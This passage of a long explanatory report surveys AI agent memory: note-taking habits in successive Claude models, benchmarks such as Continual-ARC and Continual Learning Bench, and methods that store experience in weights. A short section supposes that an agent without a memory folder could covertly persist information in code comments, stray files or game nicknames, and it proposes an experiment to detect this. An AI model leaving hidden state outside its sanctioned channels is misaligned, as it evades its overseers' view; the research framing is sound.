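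Nearly all of these experiments also use small models, with between 4 and 32 billion weights, often from the 2024 Qwen2.5 series. Chen and colleagues used a 7B model on ALFWorld because Qwen3 32B solves most of the tasks easily. A larger untrained model can therefore get most of the 40 points that training added there.

### Can a frontier model with a plain prompt close the gap?

Few studies give a frontier model the same memory as the trained model. The trained 32B agent of Wu, Zhu and colleagues scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 (51.4 against 49.5 in Crafter, and 30.0 against 27.5 in MiniHack). But the Claude scores come from a public leaderboard, where the model played without the researchers' files and prompts. The comparison shows that good memory can make up for a smaller model, but not how well Claude would do with the same files. MemHarness compares its trained model with GPT-4o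 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now well behind the frontier.

Engram gave frontier models its notes and reports that its trained models outperformed them. But its cost argument refers to frontier models "of similar accuracy", so at least some of them must come close. A company might therefore train a small model mainly to save money.

Kumar (2026) makes the best argument for waiting for better models in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, a post by the company Hatchery. Hatchery's agent keeps a complete log of events and searches it with database queries. Kumar reports that this matches or beats specialised memory systems on all the major memory benchmarks, that it improves as the model gets stronger, and that dreaming adds nothing for strong models. Kumar's reasoning resembles that of Chen and colleagues, because a log also lets the model see the question before choosing what to look up.

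The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods such as search and learning eventually beat systems built on human expertise. Kumar uses the essay to argue for search, but Sutton's claim also covers learning, so it could equally support training a model to search its log well. Keeping everything also causes problems that may not show up in a benchmark, since a log of a year's work is slow to search and hard to clear of private information.

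Newer models seem to write better notes. Lorica mentions an experiment in which an older model saved 413 memory files, while a newer one saved 10 and got much further. The newer model kept plans and rules it had tested, and left out things it could already see.

But a stronger model can still store the wrong things if nobody tells it what to keep. *Continual-ARC* is a benchmark of small grid puzzles that come back later with new inputs, so an agent does better if it remembers how to solve them. Mistakes and requests for help use up a limited budget. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) tests three agent harnesses running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. With the harnesses' normal settings, memory saved almost none of the budget. One harness loaded its notes nearly every time a puzzle returned, but the notes contained only general advice. When told to keep one working program for each puzzle, the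 same harnesses saved between 17% and 62% of the budget that learning could have saved.

This large gain came from a prompt alone. It depended on the researchers knowing that the same puzzles would return and that a program was the right thing to store. A developer who knows that much about future work should put it in the prompt before trying training.

### Reading, writing and new tasks

The case for training is strongest for reading notes. Engram's trained models beat an optimised prompt with the same notes, and MemHarness beat a model trained the same way without memory. Both learned from feedback on the task in which the model used the note. The remaining doubt is whether this holds for larger models, because a frontier model may already read notes well enough that training would mostly save money.

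The evidence doesn't yet show that training beats a good prompt for writing notes. The most careful comparison found large gains from better instructions and small, uncertain ones from training. That test isn't decisive, because the model learned from examples of its own good decisions and never from how useful its notes were in later sessions. None of these studies has run the better experiment, which would optimise a writing prompt on pairs of sessions, train a second copy of the model on the same pairs, and compare the two on projects that neither had seen.

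Transfer depends on how close the new task is to the training tasks. Trained models handle new questions and edited notes, and training on one kind of reading helps with a related kind. Auto-Dreamer's training on science experiments also carried over to household and web tasks, but Mem-T did best on conversations and worst on database sessions. A company whose agents do one stable kind of work can reasonably train for it, but if they do many kinds, raw records, a good search tool and a strong model are probably better for now.

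## Can good memory habits emerge without dedicated training?

Newer models seem to keep better notes than older ones. If they learn this as a by-product of other training, a developer could skip memory training and wait for the next release. But saying that memory habits "emerge" can mean at least three different things, and each claim needs its own evidence.

- Habits could come from task rewards. A developer gives the agent a place to keep notes and rewards only the finished task. The agent learns to take useful notes because they help it finish.
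- Habits could come with general ability. A model that gets better at coding, planning and reading also gets better at keeping notes, even if its training never involved a memory store.
- An agent could invent its own memory. Nobody gives it a place for notes, so it finds something that lasts between sessions and leaves information there.

In the billing project, task rewards would teach the agent to write the seeding note if its training included many Monday sessions followed by Thursday sessions. A newer model would write the note from general ability alone the first time it had a memory folder, because it can infer what the next session will need. An agent without a folder might invent its own memory by putting a comment in the test file, where the next session will come across it.

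The training experiments partly support the claim about task rewards. MemAgent and AgeMem both improved when rewarded for finishing the task. But both used tasks designed so that a model can't finish them without memory, so the training still targeted memory even though the reward didn't. It is harder to say whether ordinary training, on tasks chosen for other reasons, has the same effect.

### Blind agents that built maps

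Researchers saw memory emerge in simpler agents before they studied it in language models. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained a simulated robot to navigate 3D copies of real houses. At the start of each attempt, the robot receives the position of its goal, such as five metres north and two metres west. It can step forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees left or right, or stop, and it has 2,000 steps to reach the goal. Its only sensor measures how far it has moved and turned. It has no camera or sense of touch, so it can detect a collision with a wall only when a step forward takes it less far than usual.

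The robot's network was an LSTM, which keeps a running summary of what has happened. The reward depended on getting closer to the goal and reaching it. Neither the reward nor the network's design referred to maps.

In houses it had never visited, the blind agent reached the goal in 95.1% of attempts, about as often as an agent with a depth camera (94.0%). Its routes were longer, with a path efficiency of 62.9% compared with 83.0% for the sighted agent. Path efficiency compares the route with the shortest possible one and counts a failed attempt as zero. An agent that followed a hand-written rule, walking towards the goal and along any wall it hit, had a path efficiency of only 46%, even when the software told it which way to turn at each wall. With no memory of earlier steps, the blind agent almost never reached the goal. Its results kept improving as the researchers let it remember more,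 up to about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of walking.

Wijmans and colleagues tested what the memory contained by copying it into a second blind agent with the same starting point and goal. This agent reached a path efficiency of 85.0%, taking shortcuts instead of repeating the first agent's detours, and did equally well on the return journey. A second agent with an empty memory scored about 13 points lower. That gap is a fairer measure of what the memory added than the second agent's 22-point lead over the first.

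The researchers also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory alone. Its plans overlapped with the real ones by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained agent. These maps are rough, but the agent had learned to store them without any reward for doing so. Its memory was also selective, in that its past positions were harder to recover if it had passed through them on a detour. An ideal memory in Du's sense would also drop a detour, because the detour makes no difference to what the agent should do next.

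Maps did not appear in every version of the experiment. The researchers found no conclusive evidence of them in the memory of sighted agents, and they suspect that those agents had an easier way to solve the task. When they trained a blind agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorized the shortest paths, reaching every goal in that house and none in a new one. Similarly, a language model trained on only one company's software might learn that software and never learn to take notes.

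This is good evidence that task rewards can teach a network what to remember, but the conditions were easier than those a note-taking agent faces. An LSTM updates its memory automatically at every step, whereas a language model has to make a tool call to write a note. The robot was also rewarded for progress at almost every step, which made credit assignment much easier than when a note is tested days later. The LSTM already had a memory built in, so only its contents emerged from training.

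### A database that agents have to learn

The most detailed evidence on language models comes from Anthropic's tests of successive Claude models, published in November 2026. One test uses a task from *Continual Learning Bench*, which Asawa, Glaze and colleagues designed to separate learning from existing ability.

In the original task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews. Nobody tells the agent how the database is organised. It has ten tables with abbreviated column names, and the three product groups follow different conventions. Prices are in whole cents for electronics, for example, and in dollars for office products and musical instruments. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward for a correct answer is

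$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{queries used}}{15}$$

A wrong answer earns 0. One question asks how many verified purchases there are in electronics. An agent that already knows the right table, and that the column "vrf" marks verified purchases, needs one query and earns 0.93, while an agent that needs three queries earns 0.80. After question 20, the database changes without warning. One table gets a new name, the electronics products get a second price column with updated prices, and some dates move into new columns. Notes from the first half can therefore mislead the agent in the second.

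A strong model could score well here without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues also run each system with no access to its earlier experience. The difference between the two rewards is the gain. To compare systems that start from different levels, they divide it by the most the system could have gained:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with experience}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

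In Anthropic's version, as 机器之心 describes it, each question starts a new session, and only a memory folder carries over. After Claude answers, the software gives it the correct answer, and Claude can then write a note. After each mistake, a good note-taker can record it, guess the cause, test the guess and save the result as a rule. For example, if an answer about electronics prices is a hundred times too high, the agent might guess that the prices are in cents, run a query to check, and write "divide electronics prices by 100" along with the evidence.

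Successive models completed more of this loop.

| Model | What its notes contained |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Scattered files with lists of untested guesses |
| Opus 4.7 | One reference document, with some facts marked as checked and others as unconfirmed |
| Sonnet 5 | Answers marked as confirmed after grading, and corrections after mistakes |
| Opus 5 | Mostly rules with the reasons for trusting them, earlier answers, and warnings about traps |
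| Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Tested rules for answering later questions |

Opus 5 was the first model to complete the whole loop. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* gives average rewards for three of the models. The last two columns below are derived from those averages.

| | Without memory | With memory | Gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | 0.26 | 59% |
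| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.19 | 53% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.18 | 53% |

If Opus 5.5 had answered every question correctly, its rewards would correspond to about 5.2 queries per question without memory and 2.4 with it. But some of the gain may instead come from avoiding wrong answers. When Asawa and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.6 on this task, it often earned nothing on questions when it had no earlier experience, and experience helped mainly by preventing these failures.

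The scores are weaker evidence of steady improvement than the notes. Without memory, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did better than Opus 5, but with it all three ended at about the same level, so the newer models gained less from their notes. All three may be close to the practical limit, because an agent usually needs at least one query to get a number it hasn't seen, which caps most rewards at 0.93. Scores from other studies can't extend the comparison because the task comes in several versions. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), for instance, compares models on 30 questions and doesn't change the database halfway through.

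### Do stronger models learn more from experience?

Asawa and colleagues tested older models on all six tasks in the benchmark, which also include repairing code, playing poker and forecasting sales. With their simplest system, which keeps the whole history in the context window, Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved 25.4% of its possible gain and the larger, newer Opus 4.7 achieved 19.5%, though their margins of error overlap. Google's models differ more clearly, with 16.4% for Gemini 3 Flash and 6.2% for the larger, newer Gemini 3.1 Pro.

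These figures are evidence against the idea that learning from experience automatically improves with general ability. They are less direct evidence about note-taking, because the models could see their full history. When the models had to keep a notepad instead, Sonnet 4.6 achieved 18.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 9.4% and GPT-5.4 7.8%. GPT-5.4 had achieved 20.1% with its full history, so it lost more than half of its gain when it had to choose what to write down.

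Asawa and colleagues also saw models form wrong beliefs early and keep them after feedback showed their answers were wrong. The habits that Anthropic reports in newer models, such as marking which facts they have checked, address this problem.

Letta's private benchmark suggests a similar trend. In one test, a rule that appears in three places in the agent's memory has to be updated. Strong models such as Opus 5 remove the outdated versions without being told to, while weaker models make small edits and leave contradictions behind. Letta also tested how well models follow its 17 principles for agents with lasting memory, running each model six times on each principle. Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.AI, MiniMax and Kimi generally broke the principles less often than older ones, even without extra prompting. But GPT-5.5 broke them more often than GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's models did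 much better than the rest. Such large gaps between companies suggest differences in training, not only in general ability, though Letta chose the principles itself, and they may happen to suit Anthropic's models.

### Two ways of playing Pokémon

Anthropic's comparison in *Pokémon Red* covers a much wider gap between models. Each model began with a memory folder it could read and edit, and Anthropic examined the folders after about 10,000 steps. Players earn badges by beating gym leaders, so badges are a rough measure of progress.

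Sonnet 3.7, the older model that Lorica mentions, spread its 413 files over 225 folders and won one badge. It recorded almost everything, with a file for each battle, item and character. The state of the game kept changing, so the notes went out of date, and the model spent more and more of its time maintaining them. Near the end it began to build its fourth "master" folder, and over the next 17 steps it created six files and deleted nine without making a move in the game.

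Fable 5, the newer model, won four badges while keeping ten files of notes. Nine were in two folders, one for routes and one for tactics. The tenth, at the top level, held the model's current goal, its plans for the next gym and its own rules for using memory. Fable 5 left out details such as the player's money and position because the screen shows them on every turn. Opus 5.5 also kept a small set of notes, revised them as it played, and finished the game.

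After seven failed attempts at Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, Fable 5 changed the rhythm of its button presses and succeeded immediately. It then wrote a note to do the same whenever three or more attempts fail. The rule is clear and reusable, but it rests on one success in a game where catches depend partly on chance. A human player might pick up the same superstition. The note may therefore be wrong even though the model chose a sensible thing to record.

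The comparison doesn't show how much of Fable 5's progress came from its notes. Fable 5 is a far stronger model than Sonnet 3.7, and would presumably read the screen, plan and recover from mistakes better even with an empty folder. Bad notes did hurt Sonnet 3.7, which wasted 17 steps because of them. But a model that plays badly also has more failures to write about, so slow progress may have caused some of the clutter. Giving each model the other's folder would be a simple check. If Sonnet 3.7 played much better with Fable 5's notes, the notes would account for a good part of Fable 5's progress.

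### How much instruction do the models need?

In the database task, Anthropic told the models little more than that they had a memory folder. This was enough for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to benefit substantially from the folder. Anthropic then added specific rules one at a time and compared the benefit of memory with and without each rule.

The rule to record only failures removed most of the benefit for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. One likely reason is that an agent often learns as much from a correct answer as from a wrong one. An agent might use six queries to find which table holds the ratings for musical instruments and then answer correctly. Under the rule, it would write nothing and have to search again next time. Zhou and colleagues found that recording only successes can also do harm.

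Explicit guidance helped the older Sonnet 4.6 much more. The model often answered without opening its notes and rarely tested its guesses about what had gone wrong. The researchers told it to read its memory files before answering and to check its guesses explicitly. According to Lorica, more explicit instructions raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641, which fits 机器之心's statement that Sonnet 4.6's score nearly doubled. That gain closed more than half of the gap to the 0.838 that Opus 5.5 reached with memory.

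So Sonnet 4.6 already had much of the ability it needed but wasn't using it. Without any reminder, Sonnet 5 read its notes before answering nine times out of ten, while Sonnet 4.6 did so less than half the time. Part of the apparent gain in skill is therefore a change in default behaviour. General ability may explain why a model writes better rules, but it less obviously explains why a model starts checking its notes. Developers can easily change such defaults through training, whether or not they set out to train memory.

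Anthropic now tells its strongest models only to write a note when someone asks or when something is clearly worth keeping, and leaves the rest to their judgement. The database task suits this approach unusually well because the model learns the correct answer after every question and can see that the next question will be about the same database. The agents on Continual-ARC had no reason to expect the same puzzles again, and they needed to be told what to keep. The two results don't contradict each other, since the tests used different companies' models, but they suggest that good habits on one task may not carry over to a task where the model can't tell what will recur.

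### What training could explain the habits?

Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* presents the improvement as a property of its newer models, describing the latest ones as "more discerning about what to remember for a given task". 机器之心's account of the November experiments describes the models' habits in detail but doesn't mention any training that would explain them. The tests show that newer Claude models keep better notes, but not whether anyone trained them to.

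Several kinds of training could have this effect. Anthropic might have trained Claude directly on how well its notes worked, or fine-tuned it on examples of well-kept memory folders. Or it might have trained Claude on tasks that span several context windows, as OpenAI and Cursor have done with compaction, and the habit of writing useful summaries could have carried over to notes.

Ordinary coding practice may also teach good memory habits. *memory and dreaming for self learning agents*, a transcript of an Anthropic talk, describes how Claude's memory began with the CLAUDE.md file, moved to a special tool with fixed parameters, and then became a set of ordinary files. Letta credited its agent's good searching to practice with file tools, and practice at splitting and correcting files could similarly teach a model to keep notes. If some coding projects used in training contained plans or to-do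 lists that the model reread later, reinforcement learning would have rewarded good notes without anyone intending it.

That last possibility makes the claims harder to tell apart. Task rewards would produce the habit, since notes helped the model finish its work. But to an outside observer it would look like a product of general ability, because it would improve along with coding. It would count as emerging "without dedicated training" only in that the developer hadn't planned it.

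The newer models' training data could also matter. People have written a lot about agent memory since 2023, including advice to keep an index, remove outdated entries and record the evidence for a rule. Recent models were probably trained on some of this writing, which didn't exist when older models were trained.

### Has any agent invented its own memory?

None of these experiments tests this claim well, because Wijmans and colleagues' robots had a memory built into their network, and Anthropic gave its models a folder and told them about it.

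The sales forecasting task in Continual Learning Bench comes a little closer. The agent forecasts demand for a furniture retailer with three shops. Each year it receives one shop's sales for the past year, and the retailer has discarded the older records. But the agent's workspace carries over from year to year, so it can keep a copy of the data, its programs and its trained forecasting models. In the sample session that Asawa and colleagues show, the agent wrote a script that adds each new year to a growing table. Claude Code achieved 65.1% of its possible gain on this task, more than any system that only kept its history in the context window.

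When an agent saves a data file for its own later use, it is doing something much like inventing a memory, but this result is weak evidence that an agent would do so when nobody had planned for it. The researchers left the workspace in place so that agents could save files this way. Claude Code also kept one continuous conversation for the whole task, so its files weren't its only link to earlier years.

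An agent can invent its own form of memory only if it can leave information somewhere that outlasts the session. A coding agent could use a code comment, a commit message or an extra file in the project. In *Pokémon Red*, players can nickname their creatures, so an agent without a memory folder could in principle store a short reminder in a name. Training would not reward such tricks if every task started from a clean copy of everything, because nothing the model left behind could help it later.

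### An experiment that would separate the claims

A developer could test all three claims by training copies of one model in different ways. Each copy would get the same amount of training and be rewarded only for finishing tasks.

| Copy | Training tasks | What lasts between sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | Nothing |
| Single-session | Long tasks that fit in one session | Nothing |
| Notes | Pairs of linked sessions | A notes folder, which the prompt mentions |
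| Workspace | The same pairs of sessions | The project files, with no mention of memory |

The developer would then give each copy the same series of new projects, notes folder and short prompt. Each copy would do the series twice, once with its notes and once with the folder emptied between sessions. The difference in performance between the two runs is the copy's gain from memory. Measuring this gain avoids mistaking better programming for better note-taking.

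If good memory habits come with general ability, the single-session copy should gain clearly more from its notes than the untrained copy, and the notes copy should gain little more than the single-session copy. If the habits come from task rewards, the notes copy should gain much more than the single-session copy. Both could be partly true, and the sizes of these two differences would show how much each contributes.

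To test whether the workspace copy invents its own memory, the developer would take away its folder and run the second session of each pair twice, once with the project exactly as the first session left it and once with any new comments and stray files removed but the working code kept. If the copy did worse without the comments and files, the first session had left behind information that helped. People would still have to read what it left, because ordinary documentation that the agent wrote for the project's users can also help a later session.

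The experiment would be expensive with a frontier model, and only the companies that train such models could run it. In a cheaper test that needs no training, researchers could let Sonnet 4.6 answer database questions from Opus 5's folder, and Opus 5 from Sonnet 4.6's, as Eywa's developers did when they gave a small model a stronger model's notes. This would show whether the newer model's advantage lies in writing the notes or in using them, but not which training produced it. Academic groups could run the full experiment on small open-weight models, whose training they control. A negative result from a small model would be hard to interpret, though, since a larger one might easily learn the same habit.

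## Can experience be stored in the model's weights?

However well an agent keeps notes, it starts every session as the same model. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new ones. A notes folder is something like such a patient's notebook, while storing experience in the weights changes the model itself.

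### Why notes might not be enough

A notebook works well for facts such as "seed the database before running the tests." But the billing agent could also improve at things that are harder to write down, such as judging from an error message whether the code or the test setup is at fault. An experienced engineer does this quickly, but could write pages of advice about it without making a beginner much faster. Chen and colleagues found something similar with simulated household tasks, where training helped a small model more than a hand-written list of the experts' rules did.

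The usual reply is that changing weights is slow, expensive and hard to undo. In *Continual Learning, Not Training*, Jaglan and Barnes (2025) argue that retraining suits deployed agents badly because they have to adapt in real time. In their system, a "teacher" model guides a "student" model, and a lasting store keeps the guidance for later tasks. In *MEMO*, Quek, Lee and colleagues (2026) add that frequently fine-tuning a large model is expensive, can weaken its safety training, and is often impossible for outsiders when a company keeps the weights private. Weights are also harder to correct because, as Du points out, they are hard to inspect.

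### Catastrophic forgetting

New training can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new tasks "sacrifices proficiency on old tasks" (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025, *Introducing Nested Learning*).

A model with only two weights shows why learning a new task can make a model worse at an old one. Suppose both weights are 1. The old task's answer is the sum of the weights, and the correct answer is 2. The new task's answer is the first weight alone, and the correct answer is 3. Training on the new task raises the first weight to 3, so the new answer is right, but the old one is now 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would get both tasks right, but training on the new task never changes the second weight because the new task doesn't use it. In a real model, many abilities similarly share the same weights.

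The example also suggests some remedies. Training could mix in examples of the old task, a method called replay, and would then eventually find 3 and −1. It could instead change only weights that the old task hardly uses, or add a third weight for the new task. Replay takes more computation as the history grows, and adding weights makes the model bigger.

Keeping the weights fixed doesn't fully protect an agent from forgetting. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* keeps the model the same while adding tools, skills and specialist helper agents to its harness in stages, and retests the agent on tasks from earlier stages. In the worst case, performance on those tasks fell by 34.7%.

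### Learning while reading

Normally a model's weights stay fixed while it reads. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, let some of them change:

1. The model reads a block of text and tries to predict each next word.
2. The software measures the errors and adjusts part of the weights to make that block easier to predict.
3. The model reads the next block with the adjusted weights. Only recent text stays directly in view, so anything older has to survive in the weights.

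An ordinary model gains little from such small adjustments. The researchers therefore also trained the starting weights, scoring the model on how well it predicted text after adjusting, which is the "end-to-end" part of the method. With three billion weights, their model benefited from longer texts about as much as one that keeps the whole text in view, and it ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. However, these results only measure how well the model predicts the next word, and a model can do that well without being able to repeat an account number from earlier in the text.

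Titans, a design by Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni at Google Research, puts this kind of learning in a separate memory network inside the model. For each piece of text, the model produces a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and the memory $M$ learns to return the value when given the key. Its error is $\ell = \lVert M(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$. Two equations update the memory:

$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell, \qquad M_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1} + S_t$$

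The gradient $\nabla \ell$ is large when the text is surprising, meaning that the memory predicted it badly. The tenth identical line of a log changes the memory very little, while an unexpected error message changes it a lot. $S_t$ carries some of the surprise forward, so the text just after a surprising event also changes the memory. $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the old memory fades at each step. *Remember*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, notes the irony that part of the innovation is learning to forget. The developers tested Titans on texts of up to two million tokens.

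In both designs, the memory normally resets to the same trained starting point for each new text, so the model loses what it learned from the previous one. These methods are therefore a better substitute for a long context window than for a notes folder. A developer could save the adjusted weights between sessions, but would then need a separate copy for each user or project.

### Small add-ons for each user or document

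Storing a full copy of a large model for every user would be far too expensive, but a LoRA correction is small. If a developer adds a correction of width 16 to each of 128 matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, each correction has 131,072 numbers. Together they have about 16.8 million numbers, which take up 34 megabytes at two bytes each. A million users would need 34 terabytes, compared with 25 gigabytes for a million notes indexes at Claude Code's limit of 25 kilobytes each. Neither is a lot of storage for a large company, and the main cost is training each user's corrections.

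Behrouz and colleagues note that repeated updates often cause forgetting, even with lightweight methods like LoRA. LoRA's correction to a weight matrix is small, but it affects every calculation that uses that matrix.

Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) describe cartridges, add-ons that each stand in for a document. The key-value cache that a model builds while reading a long document takes up a lot of memory, and a cartridge is a much smaller, trained cache. To train it, the software has the model write questions about parts of the document and answer them with the relevant part in view. It then adjusts the cartridge until the same model, with only the cartridge, gives nearly the same answers. The model's own weights stay fixed. In the researchers' tests, cartridges matched the accuracy of keeping the document in the context window while using 38.6 times less memory.

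Storing information in the model's weights works best for documents that many people ask about and that rarely change, such as a product manual. A billing agent's notes may change several times a day, and each change would require more training.

### Changing only a few memory slots

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) reduce forgetting by changing very few weights. Their model contains a large table of memory slots and reads only a few of them for each word. Updating every slot the model reads while processing a new fact would also affect how it handles other texts, because some of those slots are used for nearly every text.

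The software therefore ranks the slots using a method borrowed from search engines. A slot scores highly if the model reads it often for the new text but rarely for ordinary text, and training changes only the highest-scoring slots. In the billing project, training would update a slot that the model uses mainly for test databases but not one that it uses for English grammar.

The researchers taught models new facts and then retested them on general-knowledge questions. Scores fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA, and 11% after sparse updates. Sparse updates taught the new facts as well as the other two methods did. This is strong evidence that much of the forgetting comes from changing weights that other knowledge depends on. But sparse updating needs a model with a memory table, which most models don't have, and it was tested on facts rather than on skills such as debugging.

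### A separate model that holds the knowledge

MeMo, a system by Quek and colleagues, trains a small second model on a set of documents. The main model stays unchanged and queries the second model.

Most of the work is preparing the training data. A language model turns the documents into questions and answers in five steps. It extracts facts, including some that the text only implies. It combines related facts, then rewrites or discards any question that makes no sense without the original document. Next, it writes questions that describe something and ask for its name, because models often can't recall a fact in reverse. For the billing project, it might write both "What prevents the 'customer not found' error?" and "What does the seeding script do?" Finally, it writes questions that can only be answered using several documents.

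The main model breaks the user's request into simpler questions, asks the memory model those questions over several turns, and reasons from the answers. The two models exchange ordinary text, so the main model can be a commercial one with private weights. The compute needed to query the memory model doesn't grow with the number of documents, because the memory model's size is fixed. Quek and colleagues report strong results on three benchmarks that require finding and combining facts.

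They also compare MeMo with other kinds of memory on six properties, including freedom from catastrophic forgetting, and MeMo has all six. But this freedom applies to the main model, and the memory model could still forget its first set of documents when trained on a second. The six properties also don't include whether a person can find and remove a wrong fact, which would be easier with a folder of notes.

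### Google's sleep phase

On 27 October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* announced a method by Behrouz and colleagues that is meant to let a model keep learning after release. The model alternates between "wake" periods, when it takes in new material, and "sleep" periods, when it is meant to store that material more permanently. A version of the method had been public since September 2025.

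The underlying model has a chain of blocks whose weights update at different speeds. One might update at every step, another every hundred steps and another hardly ever. Fast blocks hold recent information but soon overwrite it, so the software has to move knowledge into slower blocks before that happens. Sleep does this in two stages.

During consolidation, the software switches on unused weights in a slower block and switches off some in a faster one. The smaller version of the model, without the new weights, is the teacher because it has recent information that the larger version lacks. The teacher generates text, the software hides part of it, and the larger version generates a continuation. It gets a higher reward the closer its continuation is to the teacher's. New knowledge therefore goes mostly into the new weights, which leaves the old ones stable.

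In the second stage, which Google also calls dreaming, the model writes its own practice examples and trains on them with reinforcement learning, concentrating on what it has just learned. It also mixes in randomly chosen parts of itself that specialise in other subjects, which is meant to connect new knowledge to old. Dreaming in Claude or Codex, by contrast, rewrites text files and does not change the weights.

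According to IT之家's *告别知识截止日* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model handled contexts of up to about 10 million tokens, lost almost no performance on earlier languages as it learned new ones in stages, and scored higher on AIME maths problems than the methods Google compared it with. An online summary, *Language Models Need Sleep: A Consolidate-and-Dream Recipe*, reports 79.2% on the 2024 AIME for Qwen3 8B with sleep, and 80% on a test of learning ARC puzzles from a few examples. The AIME score is weak evidence of how much sleep adds, because Qwen3 8B is already good at competition maths and the 2024 contest has only 30 problems.

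The language experiment matters most for agents because it tests learning in stages. But none of these tests covers weeks of an agent's work, where the experience is messier and nobody has checked whether it is correct. A model that gains weights in every sleep phase also gets larger and more expensive to run unless other weights are removed.

### Continual-ARC compares notes with weights

In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) tested notes and trained weights on the same tasks with the same scoring. Their company, Unify, builds agent systems. The tasks are puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and software can generate any number of new grids for each puzzle's hidden rule.

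Each agent works through 200 grid puzzles based on 25 rules, and each rule comes up eight times, sometimes after a long gap. On each puzzle, the agent can ask for up to eight examples of the rule and make up to eight wrong attempts. Each example or wrong attempt uses one of the agent's 16 points, and failing the puzzle uses all 16. An agent that solves a puzzle after one example and one wrong attempt has used 2 of its 16 points, or 12.5%.

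The researchers then freeze the agent and give it 100 new grids based on the 25 rules it has met, and 100 puzzles with rules it has never seen. They compare its spending with that of the same system when its memory is wiped before every puzzle:

$$S = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}$$

Here $U$ is the share of the budget the agent used and $U_0$ is the share it used with its memory wiped. If memory cuts the share used from 80% to 60%, that is a reduction of a quarter.

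For the trained version, the agent ran on a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, with a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, as its teacher. At each point in the small model's games, the teacher showed what it would have done, and a LoRA add-on learned to imitate it. Lenton and colleagues also tried several ways of giving the small model notes, and the teacher wrote some of these notes.

| What Qwen3.5 9B could use | Saved on known rules (%) | Saved on new rules (%) |
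|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1 | −1 |
| Its own notes, with expert instructions | 3 | −1 |
| The teacher's notes and programs, with expert instructions for both models | 34 | −5 |
| All the teacher's files, in every prompt | 64 | 2 |
| Trained weights | 57 | 29 |

The last two rows are the most informative. With about 89,000 tokens of the teacher's files in its context, the small model did as well as the trained one on known rules but showed no measurable gain on new ones. The trained model had learned something that carried over to new rules. Its training text was 21.3 million tokens, 162 times the model's context window, so it could not all have fit in the prompt.

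Part of this gain came from learning to use the harness. The untrained model often failed to write a reply that the software could read, and it solved fewer new puzzles in the harness (19%) than in a plain question-and-answer loop (about 32%). The trained model solved 49%, so its gain is 30 percentage points when measured against the harness result and about 17 points, which is still large, when measured against the plain loop.

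Lorica's summary of the benchmark reports that the share of unseen puzzles solved rose from about 18% to 62%. Those figures are for two users sharing one learner, while the rise from 19% to 49% is for one user. The 62% is consistent with the researchers' own two-user result, a 40% saving on new rules. The untrained model used about 85% of its budget, so a 40% saving leaves 51%. If the trained model failed 38 puzzles out of 100 and used the full budget on each, those failures account for 38 of the 51 points, and the 62 puzzles it solved used an average of about 21% of the budget each. With one user, the average for solved puzzles is 19%.

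The researchers' records also confirm Lorica's report that the harness showed the agent the right stored rule on only 40 of 154 returns. On those 40, the agent, which ran on GLM-5.3 Flash, solved every puzzle and used 10.6% of its budget. On the other 114, it used 23.7%, about as much as with no memory.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about learning from experience, because the model was trained on a stronger teacher model's demonstrations as well as the agent's own successes and failures. When the model was trained on game results alone, learning stalled after a few early wins. A method in which the model learned from its own replies after seeing the teacher's move made it play worse. An agent with no stronger model to copy may therefore gain much less.

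The notes could also have been better. Most held a separate rule or program for each puzzle, which shouldn't help with a new rule. The researchers tried giving GLM-5.3 Flash a library of 131 basic functions from which the known rules were built, and this didn't help with new rules either. But GLM used the library in fewer than one puzzle in ten, and it already solved about 96% of the new puzzles, so it had little room to improve. Lenton and colleagues mention earlier work in which notes about general concepts did raise a model's score on ARC puzzles.

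Forgetting did not appear to be a problem, probably because each round of training replayed every earlier game. With four users and 100 rules, the trained model saved 55% on the rules it had practised most recently and 47% on those it had left longest, a difference that could be due to chance. Training this way on four users' games did no better on new rules than training on two users' games. When the researchers retrained the model once on all four users' games together, the saving rose from 39% to 46%, so the model had not learned everything it could from the games in round-by-round training.

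### Notes and weights compared

Training for one user's 200 puzzles took 263 GPU-hours and cost $1,182, plus $71 for the teacher's demonstrations, or about $6 per puzzle. Of the 177 rounds of training, 152 changed nothing because the model had already learned what it could from the games. A developer could presumably save a lot by training less often. Notes are much cheaper to write, but the teacher's files would add 89,000 tokens to every request.

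| | Notes | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of update | Seconds | About half an hour per training round in Continual-ARC; faster for methods that learn while reading, but those changes are usually temporary |
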